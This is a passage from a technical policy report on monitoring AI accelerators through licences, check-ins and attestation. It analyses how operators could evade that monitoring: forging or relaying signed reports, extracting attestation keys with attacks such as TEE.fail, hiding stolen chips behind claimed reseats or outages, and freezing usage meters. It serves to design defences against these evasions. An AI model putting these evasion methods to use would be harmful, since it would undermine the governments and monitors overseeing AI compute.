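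The last choice is who issues the licences. Petrie argues that chip makers could deliver licences signed by a regulator but should not decide who gets one, because they might approve requests to avoid bad publicity. A chip can also require signatures from several regulators or governments. The table shows the effect with three issuers.

| Signatures required | Keys a forger must steal | Issuers who must refuse to stop a chip |
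|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

Requiring all three gives the best protection against forgery, but any one government could then shut down every chip. Requiring two of three looks like a sensible starting point for a treaty. A country enforcing its own export rules could manage with one issuer if it guards the key well.

### What a missing renewal shows

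A stop in licence requests is an unreliable sign of tampering. A bypassed chip does not need licences, but its operator can keep requesting them with almost no effort to look normal.

| Condition of the chip | What the monitor probably sees |
|---|---|
| Untampered and in use | Renewals |
| Broken, switched off or cut off by an outage | No renewals |
| Bypassed by an operator who wants to stay hidden | Renewals |
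| Bypassed by an operator who does not mind discovery | No renewals |
| Untampered but resold, with the approved buyer still requesting licences | Renewals |
| Untampered but stolen | No renewals, and the chip soon stops |

Resale is a serious gap in the scheme. Petrie notes that the holder of smuggled chips would have to lie in licence applications. A shell company that lied to get export approval would probably lie again, then forward each licence to the new owner. Regular renewals therefore show that a chip is where it should be only if each request also includes a location check.

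Suppose an operator has bypassed 10 chips in a fleet of 100,000, and 1 in 1,000 untampered chips misses its weekly renewal. If the operator stops renewing the bypassed chips, about 110 renewals will be missing, and 9 percent of them will belong to bypassed chips. If the operator keeps renewing all ten on time, about 100 will be missing, all from untampered chips, so a missed renewal would be slight evidence that a chip has not been bypassed.

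A missed check-in is more informative when the operator could not have prevented it. A chip that has erased its attestation key after an intrusion cannot sign a renewal request, even if its operator wants to appear normal. Similarly, a thief cannot renew the licence of a chip that its owner has reported stolen, because the monitor will refuse.

Missed check-ins are also stronger evidence of tampering if there are signs that the chip is still working. An untampered chip stops or slows down when its last licence runs out. If a sealed power meter shows that a chip is still drawing 1,200 watts a week later, the licence check has almost certainly failed or been bypassed. If the meter shows almost nothing, the chip may be broken, switched off or gone.

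A monitor could try to create this situation by withholding licences from a few randomly chosen chips and watching whether they stop. But the operator would see which licences had not arrived and could switch off those chips by hand.

### What a renewal request should contain

In the simplest version Petrie describes, the operator collects its chips' identity numbers and emails them to the regulator. This proves only that someone knows the numbers. Nonces from embedded security blocks are no better evidence. The blocks hold no secret, so nothing ties a nonce to a particular chip, and an operator could send random numbers generated on a laptop.

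A request is evidence about a chip only if the chip signs it, and the signed statement should cover more than the chip's identity. Intel On Demand offers a modest precedent. According to Intel's documentation, its attestation service could verify both a certificate of the processor's state and one of its metered use. For an AI chip, a useful request would contain:

- **The monitor's nonce.**
- **The firmware measurement and the lowest version the chip will accept**, to show that it loaded firmware with a licence check and cannot go back to a version without one.
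- **The serial number of the last licence used and the number still stored**, to reveal hoarding.
- **Two usage readings from different parts of the chip**, such as clock cycles and energy.
- **The permanent restart count and any tamper alarms.**
- **A timed reply to a nearby landmark.**

The restart count helps reveal a trick that Petrie's design would otherwise allow. Suppose an operator freezes the usage meter. The allowance never runs out, so the chip stops using new licences, and the serial number in its requests stops rising. The operator can hide this by restarting the chip once a week, since each restart discards the old allowance and uses a new licence. The serial numbers then rise at the normal rate, but the restart count rises with them.

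An operator could also disable only the part that halts the chip. Even this request would then look normal, because the meter would still count correctly and the chip would still use its licences on schedule. The operator would not yet have broken any usage limit, but could keep using the chip after being refused a licence. The monitor might not find out until it withheld a licence and the chip kept working. All of these checks also assume that the attestation key has never left the chip.

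### Raising an alarm or disabling the chip

When a licence lapses under an alarm-only scheme, the monitor learns that the renewal is late, but the chip keeps working. Under a disabling scheme, the chip stops or slows down.

An alarm-only licence is in effect a scheduled report with an expiry date. It needs no throttle, so a mistake leads to an awkward phone call for the operator rather than the loss of a day's computing. Because the operator has no throttle to bypass, the fact that a chip still works after its licence expires shows only that the renewal is late. But an operator who doesn't mind being discovered can ignore the alarm.

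A disabling licence works even if nobody investigates, because stolen chips stop when their allowance runs out, wherever they are. The licence should also make innocent lapses rarer, because an operator whose chips are about to stop has a strong reason to fix the fault or contact the monitor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such licences for a larger purpose, as a "pause button" with which governments could halt dangerous AI development on chips already in use.

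The power to disable chips makes errors much more serious. In the example above, a disabling scheme could stop about 100 untampered chips a week, and a large training run could stall if it depended on some of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* considers a worse case, in which an attacker permanently disables all the chips by destroying every copy of the monitor's signing key. It recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places. Chip companies object more broadly to disabling schemes, which they see as kill switches.

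The proposed US Chip Security Act would require location tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's cosponsors, has planned a separate licensing bill.

A monitor can treat an expired licence as an alarm at first and slow the chip only after a grace period. The alarm alone may be enough for a known shipment that inspectors can visit. Disabling the chips is more useful where theft or open seizure is likely, because a monitor who learns that they are gone may have no other way to stop their use.

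## Deciding when a missed check-in is an alarm

The idea of treating a device's absence as a sign of tampering comes from research on wireless sensors. Hundreds of cheap, unguarded sensors might monitor a factory or a stretch of countryside, so an attacker could open one and copy its keys. This usually requires switching the sensor off or carrying it away, and the rest of the network can detect that it has stopped transmitting.

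Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA*, combined this idea with remote attestation. Their protocol works as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, each device signs a short message containing its identity and the time. This is its *heartbeat*.
2. The device sends the heartbeat to its neighbours, which check it, record it and pass it on until every device has a copy.
3. If a device's heartbeat does not arrive by the deadline, the others record that device as absent for that round.
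4. The monitor later collects these records together with the devices' attestation reports.

An attacker who extracts a key can sign heartbeats from then on, but the other devices have already recorded the ones that are missing. For this to work, the longest absence that could go unrecorded must be shorter than the time it takes to capture a device:

heartbeat interval + 2 × clock difference + delivery time < capture time

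With hourly heartbeats, clocks that differ by up to one second and a delivery time of two seconds, the left side comes to one hour and four seconds. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that malware could defeat the scheme by changing the clocks of the devices receiving the heartbeats, so that a late heartbeat appeared to be on time. They therefore require a clock that software cannot alter.

In simulations with slow radio links, one round took about 13 seconds for 1,000 devices. But every heartbeat has to reach every device, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of devices. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol also produces false alarms when a device breaks or a message gets lost.

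### Later protocols

*SCAPI* (Kohnhäuser, Büscher and colleagues, 2017) reduced the traffic by reversing the direction of the heartbeat. One device, the leader, sends out a new random secret each period. To receive it, a device has to show that it holds the previous secret. A device that is offline for a whole period misses a secret, so it cannot get any later ones and is locked out of the network.

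The check-in period can be at most half the time an attack takes. Each device holds the secrets for the current period and the next, so an attacker who needs at least two periods to open it will find only secrets that have expired or are about to. In a simulation in the preprint *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, a network of 500,000 devices distributed a new secret in less than 2.3 seconds, and each device exchanged about 104 bytes per period.

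The lockout can wrongly exclude devices with poor connections. In another simulation, 60 devices moved at random and often lost contact with each other. On average, the network ran for only 2.4 days before it locked out an untampered device.

*On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking groups of devices. It sorts the methods for detecting physical attacks into heartbeats, regular changes of a shared secret, and attestation so frequent that there is no time for an attack between two reports. *US-AID* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Tsudik, 2018), for example, presents a protocol that uses heartbeats and has neighbouring devices check each other, without needing a central verifier.

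A chip monitor can use the timing from these protocols, but it shouldn't rely on chips to monitor one another. DARPA assumes that at least one device has not been captured. SCAPI can identify which devices an attacker has captured only if more than half are untouched. The operator of a data center has physical control of every chip in it, so the chips' records of one another are weak evidence. It is safer for each chip to report directly to the monitor, which can use its own clock to decide whether a report is late. If 100,000 chips report hourly, the monitor receives only about 28 reports a second.

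### Does tampering take an accelerator offline?

For attacks that involve opening the chip, the assumption looks sound. Ibrahim and colleagues say such attacks take from several hours to weeks. Even an attacker who probes the chip while it is running must first switch it off to cut through the packaging. An accelerator with a large heat sink and memory packed around it is unlikely to be quicker to attack.

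Other attacks don't require the chip to be absent. An attacker may be able to work out a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs normally, in a few minutes to a day. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude these attacks, arguing that somebody would probably notice the bulky equipment next to the device. In a data center, however, the people who would notice it work for the operator. Ahmadi and colleagues found that few of the 40 protocols address attacks of this kind. Attacks through firmware bugs don't require an absence either.

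Repairs can also cause missed check-ins. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes how Google diagnoses broken machines in its data centers. A machine may hold eight H100s, and when one component fails, the whole machine stops working. It then goes through many hours of tests. If it fails them, a technician repairs it and the tests start again, sometimes for several rounds. Many faults need only a *reseat*, in which the technician removes a part and plugs it back in.

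Reporting a reseat would be excellent cover for tampering. An operator could take a GPU out of its server, keep it for a day, put it back and say it had only been reseated. The monitor couldn't ask to see a broken part, because a reseat doesn't replace one, and a real reseat would leave the same gap in the check-ins.

An unbroken series of check-ins is more informative than a gap. If the chip's key was safe to begin with, an unbroken series makes it unlikely that anyone has opened the chip, while a gap shows only that someone could have opened it.

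### Setting the interval and the threshold

Suppose 100,000 chips are each due to check in every hour, and 0.1 percent of check-ins go missing at random because of lost messages and busy servers. Of the 2.4 million check-ins due each day, about 2,400 will be missing.

If every missed check-in raised an alarm, the monitor would have to handle 2,400 alarms a day. SCAPI's lockout would be worse because it would exclude 100 untampered chips in the first hour and half the fleet within 29 days.

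Waiting for several misses in a row removes nearly all of these false alarms. If misses are independent, the chance that a given check-in and the two before it are all missed is 0.001³, or one in a billion. But a chip can then be missing for longer before anyone asks about it.

| Misses in a row that raise an alarm | False alarms a day from random misses | Longest absence without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
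| 1 | 2,400 | Almost 1 hour |
| 2 | 2.4 | Almost 2 hours |
| 3 | 0.0024, or one every 14 months | Almost 3 hours |

The longest absence that raises no alarm is generally about the check-in interval multiplied by the number of consecutive misses the monitor requires. With hourly check-ins and a threshold of three, the alarm comes two hours after the first missed deadline, so a chip can be absent for almost three hours without raising it. That limit is just about short enough to catch the quickest of the invasive attacks that Ibrahim and colleagues describe.

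The monitor could get the same three-hour limit by asking for a check-in every three hours and raising an alarm at the first miss, but this would produce 800 false alarms a day instead of one every 14 months. Asking for check-ins more often and allowing a few misses is much better, at least for faults that clear up by the next hour.

An operator who knows the threshold might keep each absence just below it. To detect this, the monitor can also count each chip's misses over a month. A chip has 720 hourly check-ins in that time and should miss fewer than one on average. If misses are random, a chip somewhere in the fleet would miss ten or more in a month about once in 150 years.

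### How many chips really go silent

Waiting a few hours before treating missed check-ins as an alarm won't filter out broken chips, because they will keep missing check-ins. If 9 percent of the chips failed each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 25 a day.

The 9 percent is only an assumption, and Meta has published more recent data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of them. The most common causes were the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, at 22.9 percent of all interruptions, and devices on the PCIe connections inside the server, at 18 percent.

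With eight GPUs in each server, 100,000 GPUs would fill 12,500 servers. At Meta's rate, they would have about 29 interruptions a day, 22 of them from hardware. Other published figures vary a good deal. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) quotes an estimate for clusters of 100,000 GPUs, *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes failure rates from IBM, and the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster with thousands of GPUs. The last two give percentages without specifying what they are percentages of, so the table's figures for them assume percentages of servers.

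| Source | Published rate | Failures a day in 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 80 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | One failure every 30 minutes | 48 |
| *ReviveMoE*, on IBM | 2 to 5 percent a month | 8 to 21 |
| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, early on | 2 percent a day | 250 |
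| *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report*, after improvements | 0.1 percent a day | 12 or 13 |

The measured Meta figure seems the best starting point, because it covers many GPUs and includes the causes of the interruptions. But it counts interruptions to a training job, and some of those would not stop a chip from checking in. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies of how often engineers could fix a failure by restarting the job on the same hardware. Restarting fixed 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of 256 GPUs.

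Subtracting those shares from the 22 hardware failures leaves 6 to 17 servers a day that may need a reset, repair or replacement. Since the whole server goes offline, this means roughly 50 to 140 silent chips a day, two to six times as many as the 9 percent assumption gives. A monitor should replace this estimate with the fleet's own record once it has a few months of data. The BlueLM figures suggest that new fleets may fail much more often.

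Few of these chips are gone for good. At the replacement rate given earlier, about 0.45 percent a year, operators would replace only one or two a day.

### How long repairs take

The number of chips that are silent at any moment depends on how long each one stays away:

chips silent at once = new silent chips a day × average silence in days

Published repair times range widely. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100s and H100s, reports an average of 0.3 hours (18 minutes) to service a failed server. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, on a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced accelerators, the average time to return a server to use fell from about 55 hours to 5 between March and August 2025. Even these figures assume that replacement equipment is immediately available. The main bottleneck was the schedule of the outside company that serviced the accelerators.

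With 140 chips going silent each day, an average repair time of 18 minutes would leave about two chips silent at any moment, and most would miss no more than one check-in. An average of 5 hours would leave about 29 chips silent, and an average of 55 hours about 320.

A monitor might give operators a week to finish a repair before investigating further. If repairs averaged 55 hours and followed an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few very long ones), about 5 percent would still be unfinished after a week. That is about seven chips a day, or roughly one server, which a small team could follow up by hand.

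But a week is also long enough for many laboratory attacks. Repairs take from minutes to days and invasive attacks take from hours to weeks, so no grace period can separate the two. Suppose an operator sends ten chips to a laboratory in a month when ordinary faults silence 4,200 others. Only about 1 in 420 of the silent chips would have been tampered with. The monitor can use the length of the silence to decide when to start asking questions, but the evidence has to come from what the operator can show and what the chip reports when it returns.

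A chip that repeatedly misses check-ins is not necessarily more suspicious. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* notes that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after a repair.

### One silent chip, a silent rack or a silent site

The calculations so far have treated random misses as independent, but chips in one building share servers, switches and power. If each of eight chips in a server had an independent 0.1 percent chance of missing a check-in, the probability of all eight missing the same one would be 10⁻²⁴. When all eight do miss the same check-in, they almost certainly share a cause, so the monitor should open one case for the server instead of eight for the chips.

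A network fault can also silence a whole rack. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes production figures from Alibaba, where 0.051 percent of the switches that connect a rack to the rest of the network had a critical error or crash each month. With 72 chips in a rack, 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks. If each rack had one such switch, a switch fault would silence a rack about once every six weeks. Alibaba also found that 0.057 percent of the links between servers and these switches failed each month. With one link for each of the 12,500 servers, link failures would silence about seven more servers a month.

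Signed running times and restart counts would help the monitor work out the cause once the chips check in again. After a switch fault, their running times should have continued through the gap. After a power cut, every chip in the rack should show at least one restart. If 70 chips show unbroken running times and two show a restart, a network fault does not explain those two, and the monitor should look at them separately.

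| What is silent | Likely innocent cause | What the monitor should check |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, while the others in its server still report | A faulty chip that the operator has left in place | Its earlier error history, and whether it is still in the server |
| A whole server | Repair or maintenance | The repair record and the chips' reports on return |
| A whole rack | A switch fault or power failure | Whether all the chips come back, and with matching restart counts |
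| A whole site | A network outage | Reports from other customers of the same network provider |
| Many servers in unrelated racks | A bad software update | Whether they had the same update, and whether they all return |

A single silent chip deserves attention because a fault usually takes the whole machine out of service. If a server keeps running for days with seven of its eight GPUs, someone may have removed the eighth.

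An operator could also silence a rack or site deliberately. One who wants to take two chips to a laboratory could disconnect all 72 chips in the rack from the network and blame a faulty switch. The monitor should therefore ask for one explanation of the outage but check every chip individually afterwards. During a site-wide outage, the monitor may learn nothing until the connection returns, which is one reason to let chips store signed measurements and send them later.

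Some missed check-ins are predictable. In the storage clusters described in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), planned reboots were the most common reason a machine was unavailable, and they lasted from several minutes to hours. An operator could announce maintenance in advance, listing the chips and a time by which they will return. The monitor should limit how much maintenance an operator can announce, because a false notice could hide a theft.

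### What to do after a missed check-in

The responses that take the least effort should come first, since nearly every missed check-in has an innocent cause. The times below are suggestions for hourly check-ins, and a monitor could adjust them based on how long repairs in that fleet usually take.

| Time since the last check-in | Response |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Retry every few minutes |
| 3 hours | Mark the chip as "unknown" and ask the operator for an explanation |
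| 1 day | Deadline for the explanation |
| Whenever the chip returns | Require a signed return to service |
| 7 days | Require the operator to account for the chip as under repair, stored, scrapped or lost |
| 30 days, or sooner if an answer or report does not check out | Request a visit |

**Retry.** When a device misses an attestation, Ahmadi and colleagues' HolA protocol sends frequent heartbeats until the device answers or has been away long enough for a physical attack. For chips, each retry should contain a new nonce and, where possible, use a different network route. Retries should resolve most of the 2,400 random misses a day without involving a person.

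The monitor should ask for an explanation of a missed check-in and avoid calling the chip tampered until it has one. *PADS* (2018), another protocol for groups of devices, classifies each device as healthy, compromised or unknown. A device that nobody could reach counts as unknown. This is more honest than calling it compromised, and it keeps broken chips from being mistaken for evidence of wrongdoing.

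The operator's answer should include what failed, what the technician did and when the chip should be back. Most operators will have fault codes to send, because Nvidia's driver reports them by number, and *From Detection to Recovery* used them as its main way of detecting failures. The operator controls the software that produces these codes, so a signed history of memory errors would be better evidence. The monitor can also compare an operator's explanations with other operators' explanations. At Meta, faulty GPU memory caused about a quarter of interruptions, so an operator that blames it for nearly all of its own interruptions should have to explain why.

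**A chip that comes back should provide a signed report before it resumes check-ins.** The monitor should send it a new nonce and ask for its firmware measurement, restart count, tamper alarms and a timed reply to a landmark. If the chip has the necessary sensors, the monitor should also compare its fingerprint and impedance with earlier records. This is the best opportunity to detect a laboratory attack, because the attacker would have just finished and any lasting physical change would still be there.

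None of this is conclusive, especially if the operator has copied the attestation key. A cautious monitor could check returned chips more often and inspect some of them.

**The monitor needs to account for stored and scrapped chips.** Chips can't check in while they are in storage or after they have been shredded, so the operator should report the identity and location of each one. If the manufacturer takes back faulty chips under warranty, its records can confirm part of the list. The monitor should stop accepting the keys of scrapped chips, so that a chip reported as scrapped can't check in later, and enrol their replacements as new chips. It could ask the operator to power up stored chips every few months for a signed report, or to keep them in sealed crates that an inspector can check.

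This record can reveal a slow theft that the daily alarms would miss. Suppose a smuggler wants 2,400 chips and removes one eight-chip server each day for 300 days. If 17 servers normally stop checking in each day, the theft raises that number to 18. The number already varies by about four from day to day, so nobody would notice the increase. But the removed chips never come back, so after a month 240 extra chips are missing, while a fleet of this size should have replaced only about 37.

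A monitor should request a visit when an explanation doesn't match the signed data, when a returned chip fails its checks, or when too many chips remain missing. The law may also require an unexplained silence to be reported before this stage. If the chips run on expiring licences, the monitor can stop renewing the missing chips' licences while it waits for the visit.

Some visits should be random, because a lying operator will try to keep its paperwork in order. Suppose an operator reports 450 chips scrapped in a year but sold 45 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 chips chosen at random from the list has about a 96 percent chance of including at least one that the operator cannot produce.

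## Judging whether a normal report is forged

A report can arrive on time, carry a valid signature and match every reference value, and still be false. While the attestation key stays inside the chip, the chip's own circuits and firmware determine what it signs. Once an operator has a copy, they can put any firmware measurement, restart count or temperature into a report and sign it on a laptop, and the monitor's cryptographic checks will pass as before. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that a forger does not even need to possess the chip. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area of a processor on which confidential computing relies.)

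### Forged, replayed, relayed and cloned

A *forged* report has false contents under a valid signature. A *replayed* report is an old, genuine one that somebody sends again. A *relayed* report is fresh and genuine but comes from the wrong machine, because the operator passes the monitor's challenge to an honest machine and returns its answer. With a *cloned identity*, a second device holds a copy of the chip's key and repeatedly answers in the chip's place.

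| Report | What is false | Needs a stolen key | Stopped by a nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | The contents | Yes | No |
| Replayed | The date | No | Yes |
| Relayed | The machine it came from | No | No |
| From a cloned identity | The chip that signed it | Yes | No |

A nonce only prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The attacker can still sign the new nonce with a stolen key, or forward it to an untampered machine, which will sign it.

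Relaying has proved hard to prevent. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, in which a server proves what software it is running as it sets up an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and with all seven, a user could check a legitimate server and still end up sending data to a compromised one. The weakness affected products including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

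A chip monitor is in a better position than a WhatsApp user, because it has a list of the chips it expects to hear from. If a report carries a particular GPU's signature and nobody has copied the key, that GPU signed it, however many machines relayed it. A relayed report can still mislead the monitor about which server the GPU is in and, unless the monitor times the reply, about the GPU's location.

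### What the attacks of late 2025 established

In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors.

Researchers used the WireTap attack to obtain an attestation key for SGX, Intel's older protection system, from a machine in "fully trusted status", according to The Hacker News (2025). The equipment cost about $1,000, and the key let them forge SGX reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how the researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive one of its central secrets.

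Battering RAM used a module costing less than 50 euros to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven, the university where some of the researchers work. Intel (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could use either method to target SGX attestation keys.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap work to newer servers, again for under $1,000. They extracted a key from a fully trusted Intel machine and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. The Ritual essay notes that one forged report passed at Intel's highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted keys belonging to a program inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key.

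Chuang and colleagues also defeated Nvidia's GPU attestation in TEE.fail, without taking a key from a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. The processor's report would normally show which GPU was attached, but they could now forge that report. They then ran AI software with no protection while appearing to pass Nvidia's checks.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of extracting a data center GPU's own attestation key. Nvidia states that it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. That doesn't show that the key would survive a laboratory attack. *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026) reports that a physical attack undid another factory protection, a memory limit on a card that Nvidia had built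 as a weaker version of its A100. A cautious monitor should assume that somebody will eventually extract a GPU key.

The attacks were also fast. The Ritual essay puts WireTap at under 45 minutes and TEE.fail at about 15, while the protocols based on missed check-ins assume that opening a device takes hours. Unbroken hourly check-ins are therefore weak evidence that a server processor's key is safe, and the same would be true for a GPU's key if a comparable attack appeared.

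### Why the processor makers are not fixing this

Intel and AMD say these attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and notes that it published this limit in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the later attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out any fix.

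The policy has exceptions. Intel recommends a stronger memory-protection mode on some newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers updates against a different physical attack, though it considers that attack out of scope too. But Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so servers with those processors will stay vulnerable to TEE.fail for as long as they are in use.

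This position is reasonable for ordinary cloud computing, where the customer trusts the data center to keep intruders out. Secret Labs, the developer of Secret Network, one of the affected blockchains, replied that access controls make such an attack "effectively impossible in a data center". Research designs often make a similar assumption. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models, trusts the H100 and excludes physical attacks, including swapping GPUs. A chip monitor can't make this assumption, because the operator it is checking controls physical access to the chips.

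### Tying each GPU to its server

The composite attestation described earlier places the GPU's report inside the processor's report. This catches a GPU report from the wrong machine, but only while the processor's key is safe.

A monitor can get some protection back by recording which GPUs belong in which server and checking both identities every time. An operator could then no longer present a report from an unrelated computer's GPU, because that GPU would not be on the list. The operator could still use the stolen processor key to make a listed GPU appear to be in its usual server when it was somewhere else.

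This is another reason for the GPU to sign its own readings and location replies. Someone who steals a processor key can then forge only information about the server around the GPU.

Keeping the list accurate takes work, because it changes whenever a repair moves a GPU. Confidential mode also slows GPUs a little. Nvidia claims they can run trained models at up to 98 percent of normal speed. Even at 98 percent, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would lose the equivalent of 2,000.

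### One key for each chip

If a monitor accepts reports from any genuine processor, an attacker with one stolen key can forge reports for any number of machines. Chuang and colleagues found that they could use a leaked key to sign false reports on any computer. One remedy they describe is to accept reports only from specific processors known to be in secure places.

If every chip has its own key and there is a list of approved chips, a stolen key can be used to forge reports for only one chip. If each key took 15 minutes to extract, as in TEE.fail, a smuggler who needed 2,400 keys would need 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days. This would not stop a determined smuggler, but it would give them many more chances to make a mistake or be reported by an employee.

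Separate keys require little extra work, since Nvidia's GPUs already have them. The drawback is that a permanent identity lets the monitor track a chip across owners for its whole life.

Keys can also change with the firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD does this on its server processors. In simplified form, the secret for firmware version v is a hash of the secret for the version above it:

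s_v = H(s_(v+1))

The chain starts from a root secret, s_255, which must be kept safe for the scheme to work. A processor running version 20 receives the result of hashing the root secret 235 times. It can hash once more to get version 19's secret, but it can't reverse the hash to get version 21's. If somebody steals the version 20 key, honest operators can update to version 21 and the monitor can stop accepting version 20.

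A monitor with a list of approved chips also needs somebody to confirm where they are. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, according to the Ritual essay, but a monitor that suspects the operator has little reason to trust that statement. Proof of Cloud, a joint project of several blockchain companies, instead uses human witnesses who check that a machine is where its owner claims. This suits a monitor better, but according to the essay, checking every processor by hand won't scale. A witness also can't tell whether somebody has already copied the key.

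### Revoking and replacing a key

When a monitor learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key and reject any later report signed with it. Revocation doesn't help with leaks that nobody has noticed, and it leaves earlier reports in doubt. Suppose an operator copied a key in March and the monitor found out in August. The monitor could no longer rely on the normal reports from those five months. If the monitor didn't know when the key was copied, it would have to distrust every report since it last had other evidence about the chip, such as an inspection.

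Replacing the key is harder. A key fused into a GPU at the factory can't be changed, so revoking it means the chip can never again produce an acceptable report. This would be harsh on an operator who was the victim of theft. The monitor could accept regular inspections of that chip instead, or the manufacturer could exchange it. Shen and Qin note that the attestation key in AMD's first two generations of protected server processors was also permanent, so firmware updates could not repair a leak.

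Intel's design allows some recovery because, according to the Ritual essay, a factory reset gives the processor a new identity. Endorsements of the old identity and reports forged with it then stop working. When the essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for these endorsements, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

A reset helps only if the machine then stays out of the attacker's reach. An operator who copied the old key in 15 minutes could copy the new one just as quickly. For a monitored chip, an inspector should be present at the reset, and the server should then go into a sealed enclosure.

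### One identity in two places

A monitor may be able to detect that two devices have the same key if both reply to it. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a signed reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, which means the key is within 300 km of it. In the same minute, a landmark in Hong Kong gets a reply signed with the same key in 2 milliseconds, which means the key is within 200 km of that landmark. The two cities are about 2,600 km apart, so one device can't have sent both replies.

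The general test for two landmarks a distance D apart, with round-trip times t₁ and t₂ in milliseconds, is:

D > 100 × (t₁ + t₂) km

In this example, 2,600 is far greater than 500. Allowing for private links faster than fibre would raise the 500 only to 750. The test needs no new hardware if landmarks already exist. Congestion can't cause a false alarm, because delays only make the circles larger. A positive result would be close to proof that somebody has copied the key.

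However, an operator can easily avoid this test by leaving the copy in the approved data center and keeping the real chip off the network. The test is more likely to catch a careless buyer who connects a resold chip to an outside service. The IP addresses that Nvidia's cloud verifier collects could also reveal a chip that appears in two countries. The monitor would need access to those records, which would also reveal information about honest customers.

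### Keys that depend on the chip's structure

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a secret key each time the chip needs it. The chip doesn't have to store the key while the power is off, so an attacker who opens a powered-down chip finds no key to read. Probing the circuit also tends to change it and destroy the key.

A PUF could also reduce the need to trust the manufacturer. As Gloria Z points out, the companies that generate and fuse the keys could in principle keep copies. The Ritual essay says it is almost certain that Intel and AMD do, though it also says this is speculation. With a PUF, the manufacturer would not need to know the secret key. But it would still issue the certificates, so it could certify a fake chip.

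A PUF doesn't protect a key while the chip is using it, and WireTap and TEE.fail both took keys from running machines. A PUF also has to be built into the chip from the start. The Ritual essay describes a four-year project to build a signing device of this kind.

Timing fingerprints are cheaper because they work on existing GPUs. Alpay and Alpay's method needs no special hardware or manufacturer key. A laptop with a copied key would not have the right fingerprint. But the error rates of the published methods are still too high or too uncertain for a fingerprint to count as proof in a large fleet.

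### Timed challenges

A laptop with a stolen key can sign a report, but it can't compute as fast as a GPU. A *timed challenge* checks for this speed. The monitor sends a random number, and the chip has to use it in a large calculation and return the answer before a deadline. Gloria Z describes a version that tests memory, in which the chip must quickly compute something from data it is supposed to hold, such as an AI model's weights.

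Suppose a GPU can read all 80 GB of its own memory in 25 milliseconds. If the data were on another machine, a network link carrying 50 GB a second would take 1.6 seconds to deliver it. A deadline of half a second would easily separate the two cases.

The monitor also needs the correct answers, which it gets by repeating the calculations. If each calculation takes one second and every chip in a fleet of 100,000 gets one challenge a day, the monitor has to repeat 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, of work each day. Two GPUs would be enough for this.

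If chips are challenged one at a time, a spare GPU could answer for a missing one, as noted for the tests in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Challenging the whole fleet at once is much harder to cheat, because if 2,400 of 100,000 chips were gone, the other 97,600 would have to do the work of all 100,000.

This works well only if the operator cannot split the calculation among chips. Otherwise, each remaining chip would have only 2.5 percent more work to do, and the monitor could hardly set a deadline tight enough to catch that, because chips slow down as they heat up. If each calculation fills a chip's memory and cannot be split, a chip that answers twice will take about twice as long and miss the deadline.

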